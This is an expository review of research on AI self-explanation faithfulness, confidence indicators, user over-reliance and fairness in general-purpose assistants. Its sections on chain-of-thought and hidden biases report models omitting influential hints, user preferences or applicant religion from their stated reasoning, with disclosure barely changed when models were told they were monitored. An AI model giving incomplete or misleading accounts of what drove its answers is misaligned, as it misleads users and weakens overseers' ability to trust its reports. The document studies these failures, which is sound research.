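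One assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a single chat model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same prompt. Another is that a model treats similar inputs similarly for similar reasons, yet deleting a comma can change a language model's answer. The last is that each part of the input contributes separately, which makes it meaningful to delete words and see how the answer changes.

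These objections are strongest against tests that delete or insert words. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave predictability tests out of their discussion, and Mayne and colleagues' design meets some of the concerns. It replaces one complete record with another, so no text is missing. Qwen3-32B's scores were similar across three wordings of the prompt, between 26% and 30%. To estimate the effect of randomness, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. This was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured scores were about 35%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for at most a third of Qwen's shortfall, and less of Gemma's.

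Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, raises a different worry, that what a model reports about itself depends on suggestion. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and rate their strain from 1 to 7 with each action. They could use a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and resetting the system to a neutral state. The tool did nothing, but the strain ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after the models used it.

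Ratings fell much less when the tool had a neutral description, and in Opus 4.5 they didn't fall. The soothing description produced the full effect even when the tool's response was plain. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when they were told to ignore such language and rate only the task's progress. Timing may explain part of the fall, since the description invited models to use the tool when strain was high, but Opus 4.5's ratings were still more than 1.3 points lower five actions later.

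Szeider's experiment concerns reports about a state, and there may be no fact to report. A reason for an answer is a different kind of claim. The description may also have changed something inside the models, and they may have reported that change correctly. Even so, the ratings were useless as a sign of how the task was going. An assistant that says it is "making progress" may have picked up the idea from the surrounding wording.

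### Right prediction, wrong cause

Mayne and colleagues treat an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Jacovi and Goldberg use a stricter definition, under which the explanation must reflect the process that produced the output. An explanation can meet the first definition and fail the second, because it can be consistent with everything a model does and still misdescribe how the model does it.

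In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for the model from parts that are easier to interpret and tracked how those parts influenced one another. One pathway estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

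Anyone who believed this explanation would predict the model's other sums almost perfectly, because the method it describes and the one the model used both give correct totals. But someone with no explanation would predict them almost perfectly too, so a prediction test couldn't show that the explanation was false. Only tracing the computation inside the model revealed this. Tracing captures only part of that computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words can take hours of work to analyse, so for now it can be used to check examples but not everyday conversations.

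An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict the assistant's next choice. Given another car dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen arbitrarily because it had to choose something. Checking whether that was true would mean running the same question many times to see whether the choice varied.

The right standard depends on how the explanation will be used. An employee who wants to know whether a longer record at the company would change a model's prediction needs an explanation that predicts the model's behavior. A lender under American credit rules must state the factors it considered, so a false account is unacceptable even if it predicts well.

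### Training models to disclose what changed their answer

If models can report some of what drives their answers, training might get them to report more. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. There is no fixed set of correct explanations to train on, because a word that changes one model's answer may not affect another's. The reward therefore has to be based on the model's own behaviour.

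The software gives the model a question twice, the second time with a small insertion. One question is whether Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, wanted to help or to take credit. In the second version, Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The explanation should mention the inserted word if it changes the answer and leave it out otherwise. The model receives a reward of 1 when it follows this rule and 0 when it doesn't.

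The researchers calculate the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer. If the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. If they mention every insertion, or none, the correlation is counted as zero.

Training raised the correlation from near zero to up to 0.66 on familiar kinds of question and 0.69 on unfamiliar ones. A model that no longer reacted to insertions and never mentioned them could also have earned the full reward, but its correlation would have been zero. The researchers checked for shortcuts such as copying large parts of the prompt, and found none.

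The same study also used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. Their answers reached a similar correlation of over 0.66, but the models still failed to mention the influential insertions when they explained themselves. The models had this information but left it out of their explanations until they were rewarded for including it.

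Training on one kind of influence did little to help the models disclose another. After training on random words, Llama became somewhat better at disclosing when a user's stated opinion had swayed it, but Qwen didn't, and training on opinions didn't help either model disclose the influence of random words. This matters because assistants meet far more kinds of influence than developers can train on.

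### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text becomes part of the input from which the model predicts its answer, so it can affect that answer. It may still leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint that points to a wrong option, keeping the cases where the model switches to that option, and counting how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

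In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Later studies disagree widely, partly because they count different things.

| Study | Models | Hint mentioned | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | 25% and 39% | Answers that switched to the hint |
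| Young, 2026 | 12, open | 70% (range 40–90%) | Answers that switched to the hint |
| Mehta, 2026 | 11 | 21% (range 2–57%) | All answers to questions with a hint |

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types of hint as Chen and colleagues and got 75% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the grading was looser. The grading method greatly affects the result. The 70% average comes from using a model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale words, gave 83% for the same texts. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, the first procedure gave 54% and the second 97%. Reasoning often mentions the professor and then continues as if the opinion had played no part.

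Models mentioned hints that implied rule-breaking, such as an answer from a stolen answer key, 79% of the time, the highest rate for any type of hint. When the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, they mentioned it only 36% of the time. The low rate is a concern for assistants with memory, whose replies do draw on earlier conversations.

The low average disclosure rate in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) is harder to interpret because it includes answers that the hint didn't affect, where there was nothing to disclose. When asked afterwards, the models said in 99% of cases that they had noticed the hint. Mehta takes this as evidence that they had chosen not to report it, but a model could have found the hint by rereading the question before answering the follow-up. Telling models to look for hints and report them raised the rate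 to 100%, but it also led them to report hints in 68% of questions that contained none and made their answers less accurate.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. In Young's tests, a simple word search found the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also found that only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55% of cases, while only the answer did in 0.5%.

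Hints in exam questions are artificial, and an assistant more often picks up cues about what its user would like to hear. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning of 15 open models for a statement that the model was tailoring its answer to such cues. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and has evidence of the user's politics. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrives either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the assistant has used.

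In all 15 models, such statements were rarer when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and rarer when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed its gap by at most 7 points. Some answers might have matched the user's view anyway, so a missing statement does not always mean that an influence went undisclosed. Still, the cues that models disclosed least often in their reasoning are the kind an assistant finds when it searches a user's files or stored notes.

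All these studies count it as a failure when a model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a hint that a professor favors option C might lead a model to examine C more closely, find an argument for it, and choose it because of that argument. The written reasoning would then be incomplete but would contain no false reason.

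Researchers test whether an answer depends on the model's reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. Results vary with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, and that a model may keep reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. The steps shown for a hard calculation are therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer than lengthy reasoning about an easy question.

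Researchers can also check an explanation against signals inside the model. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes of a model's internal activity to predict, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. These probes did as well as a model judge that read the entire reasoning text, and probes applied after the reasoning did better than the judge. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translate the model's internal activity at each reasoning step into words, then train a classifier on those words to find where the reasoning stops being faithful.

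Written reasoning isn't clearly better than an ordinary explanation. Mayne and colleagues found that observers gained less from the Qwen 3 models' reasoning than from the models' explanations. The reasoning was about five times as long and didn't single out the factors that mattered most.

### Biases that the reasons leave out

In the experiments with hints, the researchers planted the influence and so knew what to look for, but in practice nobody knows which influence to check. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that a model's reasoning doesn't mention. They tested seven models on decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions.

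A language model first reads 30 of the applications and suggests features that might affect decisions, such as gender, religion or a formal tone. For each feature, the software writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite, and gets a decision on each. If clearly more decisions change in one direction than in the other, the feature has an effect. If the reasoning cites such a feature in no more than 30% of the responses to the pairs in which the decision changed, the software reports an unverbalized bias. "Bias" here means a systematic effect, which may or may not be unfair.

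Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion rather than a majority one, a net difference of about 93 decisions over 2,500 pairs. The reasoning cited religion in only 12% of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair with identical finances, the stated reason for rejecting one applicant was a high debt-to-income ratio, while the stated reason for approving the other was that a good credit record outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, so a reader would have to compare them to notice the inconsistency.

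Other unverbalized effects were of similar size, mostly 2 to 6 points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic one favoured minority applicants. The two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone or in proficient English. There was no sign that training a model to reason makes it more open about what influences its answers. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unverbalized biases on the loan task as a related model without that training.

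Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest hidden effects. Of 30 hidden effects that the software reported in the other six models, 17 had no significant effect on Grok's decisions, and another ten didn't count as hidden because Grok mentioned them. But the software treats a detail as disclosed whenever the model mentions it as a factor in the decision, even to deny that it mattered. Grok sometimes described a detail as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the software then didn't count its influence as hidden, whether or not the denial was true.

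To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain features. The method caught 85% of the biases that the model was told to keep out of its reasoning, and correctly ignored all those that the model stated openly. It can miss a bias that the first language model doesn't suggest, and an edit meant to change one feature may change others. A separate check for such edits removed 42% of the suggested features, but some faulty edits probably remained.

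An effect of three or four points leaves most individual decisions unchanged, so most explanations that don't mention religion leave out nothing that affected the decision. When religion did affect the decision, the explanation looks just like the others, so finding these cases requires running the same application again with only the applicant's religion changed.

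## What do users do with stated confidence, sources and explanations?

Well-calibrated confidence and faithful explanations are only useful if people react to them sensibly. A reader may ignore a warning, take "85% confident" to mean that someone has checked the answer, or believe a wrong answer because the reasons sound good. Researchers study this by comparing what people do when they see answers with and without stated confidence or explanations.

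### Confidence labels and first impressions

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) combined eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151. The survey and experiment participants were all American adults who used AI at least once a month.

Each participant in the experiment studied one screenshot of a phone chat for at least 30 seconds. The user in the chat asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or how much of the blood-pressure drug labetalol to take. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as watering the plant every day or starting on 500 mg of labetalol instead of 100. The answer came with one of the following:

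- no indicator
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources and a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt

The researchers assigned the confidence level at random, so it was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. It still affected people's judgement about as much as correctness did. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. Both differences are small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and there was no sign that the confidence level affected them less when it was misleading.

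The form of the indicator mattered little. Trust was highest with plain labels and source icons and lowest with percentages, but the differences were again only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, trust no longer depended on which indicator participants had seen, and they trusted right answers almost two standard deviations more than wrong ones. People don't need an indicator once they know whether an answer is right, but indicators can still be useful because users rarely get such a clear verdict and often have to act on their first impression.

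Among participants who saw a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. But Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people rejected accurate advice more often when the AI expressed low confidence, and accepted wrong advice more often when it expressed high confidence. Participants also found the AI more useful when its confidence was high, which gives developers a reason to overstate it.

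### More trust, worse decisions

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a rating. Reliance is behaviour, in this case accepting an answer and acting on it. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

Trust can rise while appropriate reliance falls. In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Users who see fluent explanations with the answers trust the assistant more, and accept more of what it says, than users who see only the answers.

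| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 65 | 56 + 21 = 77 |
| With explanations | 63 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 87 | 63 + 6 = 69 |

When users see explanations, they accept 22 more answers but make eight fewer good decisions. A developer who measured only trust would consider the explanations a success.

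The comparison also depends on the assistant's accuracy. Suppose it gets 90 of the 100 questions right, and both groups accept the same shares of right and wrong answers as before. The first group accepts 72 right answers and rejects 7 wrong ones, making 79 good decisions. The second accepts 81 and rejects 2, making 83, so the explanations now help. In this example they help whenever the assistant is right more than five times in six. Many experiments include far more wrong answers than a good assistant normally gives. A feature that does badly in such an experiment could still increase the number of good decisions in everyday use, although one bad decision about a drug dose may outweigh many good ones about houseplants.

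### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional assistant whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. They counted any supporting detail for the answer as an explanation, faithful or not.

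Explanations made participants rely more on the assistant's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both explanations and sources made participants more confident in their own final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. Participants relied less on these wrong answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or with none. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the contradictions arose naturally and in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Still, when Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT and think aloud, those participants also treated contradictions as a sign that the answer was unreliable. Users would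 lose this sign if an assistant wrote more coherent explanations for its wrong answers.

People can over-rely on an AI system even when its explanations come from an analysis of the system itself. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI means explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave 306 participants a loan classifier to consult. Participants first decided alone whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw the classifier's prediction and could change their minds. They could use five explanation methods, including SHAP scores and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. Some participants found these on a dashboard, and others asked for them in a chat.

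The chat gave people a somewhat better understanding of the classifier and more trust in it than the dashboard did. Both groups clearly over-relied on the classifier, and a chat powered by a language model made this worse. He et al. suggest that a likely cause is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have explored some explanations think they understand the system better than they do.

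### Length and a friendly tone

Readers also judge an answer by features unrelated to whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 301 American participants to read a model's answers with their explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Participants did not see the model's own probability, which the researchers took from the answer letters for multiple-choice exam questions and from P(True) for short trivia questions.

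The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is how much further readers' estimates are from the model's accuracy than its own probabilities are. The discrimination gap is how much worse readers are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the paper's made-up example, a model has 46% confidence in its answer, while a reader who sees the explanation has 95%.

The first experiment used the explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o wrote by default. Its 122 participants tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The choice of questions may have contributed. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50–63% right. A participant who expected an assistant's usual accuracy would have been too optimistic however the explanations were worded.

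The second experiment, with 179 participants, avoids this problem by comparing different explanations for the same questions. The researchers prompted the models to write explanations of three lengths, each opening with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the opening words matched the model's internal confidence, which was a useful guide to its reliability.

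A friendly tone can have a similar effect to length. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), McVerry describes an experiment by the media researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They told 477 people they were testing a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one prepared question and got false information back, for example that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Because all the answers were false, the experiment can't show whether a friendly tone would sway people equally when the answer was right, which would do no harm.

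Liao and Sundar also tested ways to get people to check answers. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two groups had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, which was optional for one group and compulsory for the other. A fourth group had neither. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those with a choice clicked it. People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the button may not fully explain their lower trust.

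### People who stop saying "I don't know"

Models often guess because tests reward them for it, and people who consult a model may start guessing too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, for advice. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, because when advice is usually right, it is hard to tell whether people who follow it are using good judgement or deferring blindly.

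In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions and people with AI declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment with 843 participants, some also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives that experiment's results, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two figures.

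| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI available, no money | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Access to AI turned some "I don't know" responses into wrong answers. When no money was at stake, it also cut the share of right answers by more than half, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 76 out of 100 and people without it averaged 30, although those with AI were right 10% of the time and those without it 28%.

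Financial incentives helped only a little. At the rates in the table, someone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing. People with AI lost an average of about 36 cents, while people without it lost about 3 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the effect to "merely having access" to AI, but most participants with access used it. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with no money at stake asked for advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. The results therefore mostly concern people who had read a wrong answer, though they didn't need to have asked for it. In the last experiment, advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries often do in search engines, and the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

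The experiments did not vary how confident the advice sounded, so it is unclear whether people would have declined to answer more often if the assistant had expressed doubt. They also did not test an assistant that is usually right. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the researchers' questions correctly, so the large drop in accuracy does not apply to everyday use. People who use an assistant day to day might still say "I don't know" less often, because they often can't tell from a fluent answer alone whether it is good.

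### Numbers, words or sources

Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because percentages seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the reply that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the assistant had already checked the answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several participants switched between meanings during the interview.

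Calibration tests use only the first of these meanings, so even a perfectly calibrated 85% could mislead someone who takes it to mean "verified" or "85% of the sentences are true". The interviewees wanted to know how the assistant had arrived at the figure, and one suggested highlighting the doubtful parts of a reply instead of rating all of it. However, Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

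Words fit more naturally into a conversation and can apply to a single claim, but people disagree about how likely "very likely" is. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), an earlier experiment led by Kim, studied answers in which the model expresses doubt in the first person. According to Warren and colleagues, such phrases affected both trust and reliance, but the effects depended heavily on the exact wording. A hedge can also make no sense. In Warren's own experiment, one low-confidence answer followed a calculation based on Newton's second law with "There may be disagreement in the math world".

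No experiment described here shows that numbers lead to better decisions than words, or the reverse. Percentages earned the least trust in Warren's experiment, but that doesn't make them worse, since less trust is better when the answer is wrong. To compare them, researchers would need to show people confidence levels that match the model's real accuracy, then count how many right and wrong answers people accept. Steyvers and colleagues came closest to this for words, but they measured people's estimates of accuracy, not how often people relied on the answers.

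Sources let people check a claim even when the model's stated confidence is unreliable. They are also the only one of the three that, in Kim's experiment with Theta, reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. Their weakness is that people have to open them. In Warren's survey, reviewing the assistant's sources was among the most common ways of checking an answer, and asking it for a confidence rating was among the least common. But only 14 of the 1,000 respondents said they always checked, and one interviewee admitted they probably wouldn't click if they were in a rush. In Kim's 2024 experiment, participants rarely clicked the links.

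The interviewees suggested showing the relevant passage from the source next to the claim, so that checking takes seconds. This would also help with another of their complaints, that links sometimes led to websites that didn't exist. Source icons can also be combined with a sentence of confidence or doubt. Participants in Warren's experiment who saw this combination were the most satisfied that they had enough information to judge the answer. They rated this at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for people who saw the confidence bubble. The difference is small, and the ratings measure how informed people felt rather than how well they judged the answer.

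### Using an assistant for months

Each of these experiments took place in a single sitting. Warren's participants saw one screenshot and had no decision to make, and Marcoccia's answered six questions. People who use an assistant every day might learn how reliable its "85%" is, or they might stop noticing it. They might also learn which of their topics it handles badly, or gradually lose the habit of checking its answers. A short experiment can't show which of these would happen.

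How users' trust changes with experience depends largely on whether they find out about mistakes. A user whose code crashes learns at once that the assistant was wrong and can adjust how far to trust its next piece of code. But if the assistant gives a false date for a battle, the user may never find out, so repeated use would give them no reason to discount its confidence. Warren's experiment covers only the case where users find out, and only for one answer.

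People's predictions about their own behavior are a poor substitute for long-term data. One interviewee told Warren and colleagues that after a confident mistake, "I would probably not use AI again". Yet 81% of survey respondents, all of whom still used AI at least once a month, said that a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate information in the past 30 days. Because the survey excluded people who used AI less often, it can't show how many others had given up on it after a bad answer.

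## What would it mean for a general-purpose assistant to be fair?

Even a program built for one narrow task usually cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. A general-purpose assistant performs countless tasks, and some researchers conclude that nobody can make such an assistant fair in any rigorous sense.

### Fair rules that conflict

Suppose a company uses a classifier to choose whom to interview, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. Fifty are qualified in the first group and 20 in the second. In each group, the classifier accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

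| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

This satisfies equalized odds, because equally qualified people have the same chance of being accepted in either group. But an employer who knows these figures has a reason to prefer accepted candidates from the first group. To raise the qualified share of those accepted from the second group from 50% to 80%, while still accepting 16 qualified people, the classifier could accept no more than 4 unqualified people from that group. An unqualified applicant would then have a 5% chance of being accepted in the second group and a 20% chance in the first, which violates equalized odds.

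Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. Their theorem covers any method that gives each person a probability of being qualified. It asks for calibration within each group, and for qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, as must unqualified people. Call these two averages x and y. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of qualified people in each group, so in the example

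$$50x + 50y = 50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 20x + 80y = 20$$

All three conditions can be met only if prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0) or both groups have the same share of qualified people. Even approximate fairness requires the data to come close to one of these two cases.

The same conflict lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Critics found that it wrongly rated African-American defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its probabilities were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims can be true, and a human judge would face the same trade-off.

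### Four obstacles for an assistant

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that a general-purpose language model cannot be made to meet even one demanding fairness criterion across its many uses. They give four main reasons.

Developers can't remove group membership from free text the way a bank can delete the gender column from its records. A language model might learn from a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she comes from Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" would also remove the hint that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Models can also predict a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary posts.

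This is correct, but it rules out only the weakest criterion. The example of the insurer and the red cars showed that a system can ignore group membership and still be unfair, so being unable to ignore it doesn't make fairness impossible.

The second reason is that one model serves too many populations and uses. Gender should not affect a loan decision, but it may matter in an email about a conflict at work, and pregnancy matters in medical advice. A model without any potentially sensitive information would be of little use. Checking every case is also impractical, because five attributes with four categories each already make 1,024 combinations, and each use may need its own criterion.

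Anthis and colleagues support this step with a theorem from *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021). A representation is a processed version of data on which other people train their own classifiers. Apart from trivial cases, no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and still allow accurate predictions on both. But *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that approximate guarantees for unknown tasks are possible if the representation distinguishes less between people. The theorem also concerns a representation fixed without knowledge of the task. A chat model receives the task in the prompt and can, at least in principle, use gender for the email and ignore it for the loan.

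The third reason is that a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) considers two advertisers competing for one space on a web page. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement half the time. A grocery service bids for the first person 80% of the time and for the second 20%, because the first is more interested in groceries. When both advertisers bid, the grocery service always wins. The first person therefore sees the job advertisement 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time and the second 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, although each advertiser is fair by itself.

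An assistant may likewise combine a chat model with memory, web search and an image generator, so the whole product needs to be tested, not only its parts. Dwork and Ilvento also show how to build fair combinations. The website could toss a coin to choose an advertiser and only then let that advertiser decide whether to bid. Each person would then see the job advertisement 25% of the time.

Finally, an assistant can bypass the people whose content it uses. Researchers often judge whether a search engine is fair to websites or businesses by how it distributes visitors among them. This measure still works when an assistant recommends coffee shops in San Francisco. But when it explains how to roast coffee beans, it can draw on several websites and send readers to none of them. Exposure is then a poor measure of fairness, because the sites are equal only in getting no visitors. Whether the assistant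 could treat publishers fairly in another way, such as by linking to them or paying them, remains an open question.

### No general certificate

Together, these reasons make a strong case that no developer can certify an assistant as fair for everyone in every use. They don't show that an assistant must be unfair in any particular use. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their claims "were not developed mathematically" and that new frameworks might get around the obstacles.

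*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives an example of a narrower guarantee. An analyst wants invented stories about job applicants to test an employment service. The analyst supplies each applicant's age and sex, and the software fills in education, employment and salary. The analyst decides that sex may affect salary through education but not directly. The software fits a statistical model to census data, removes the direct effect of sex on salary, draws the applicant's details from the adjusted model, and has the language model write the story around them.

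The formal guarantee holds only if the user removes every discriminatory effect and the causal assumptions are correct. It covers the adjusted statistical model but not the wording of a story, which could still contain a stereotype. Even so, a guarantee is possible once someone has specified the task, the population and the permitted causes of difference, none of which are specified for a general-purpose assistant.

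Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating assistants by context. They want testers to start from a real use and the harm it could cause, and they doubt that artificial tests, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, can settle whether a model is fair. This would require developers to share information about how people use their products. Because there are too many contexts to study by hand, they also suggest using AI to generate and grade tests, but warn that this could mean "bias all the way down".

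In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) divide responsibility for fairness between companies that supply models and companies that build products with them. Suppliers should study how their development choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. Product companies are closer to the users, so they should test for unfairness in their products and disclose how they personalize answers. These duties produce information, and Raman and colleagues accept that transparency alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

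### Helping the user and judging other people

What counts as fair depends partly on whose interests are at stake. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, distinguishes fairness towards the user from fairness towards people whom the system ranks or judges. Helping a user write their own résumé involves the first kind, while screening other people's résumés involves the second.

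Screening résumés is a third-person task much like lending, with applicants, a decision about each and perhaps a later record of who did the job well. The group criteria therefore apply, and so do the conflicts between them. Someone who asks for help with their own résumé is not competing with the assistant's other users, and there is no acceptance rate to equalize. First-person fairness here means giving equally good help without relying on stereotypes, such as by steering Mary towards nursing and John towards medicine. Such differences have to be measured separately from bias in screening.

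A detail can be relevant when an assistant is helping someone but improper when it is evaluating them. A woman who wants to explain a career break for childbirth on her résumé needs the assistant to take it into account, but an employer's screening tool should not mark her down for it. One conversation can raise questions of fairness to both the user and someone else. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, Lakisha asks for a reference letter for Emily, who is applying for a job at Harvard. The assistant could serve Lakisha well and still describe Emily in a way that harms her chances.

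### When groups call for different answers

Counterfactual tests usually count any change in the answer as a sign of bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that treating groups alike is sometimes wrong. For example, Claude said that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and Gemini suggested the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

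They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between two groups, and half call for treating them alike. Four sets are descriptive, meaning their answers depend on facts. One question asks whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews or to Presbyterians, and the correct answer under American law is Reform Jews. The other four sets are normative and depend on values. One question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

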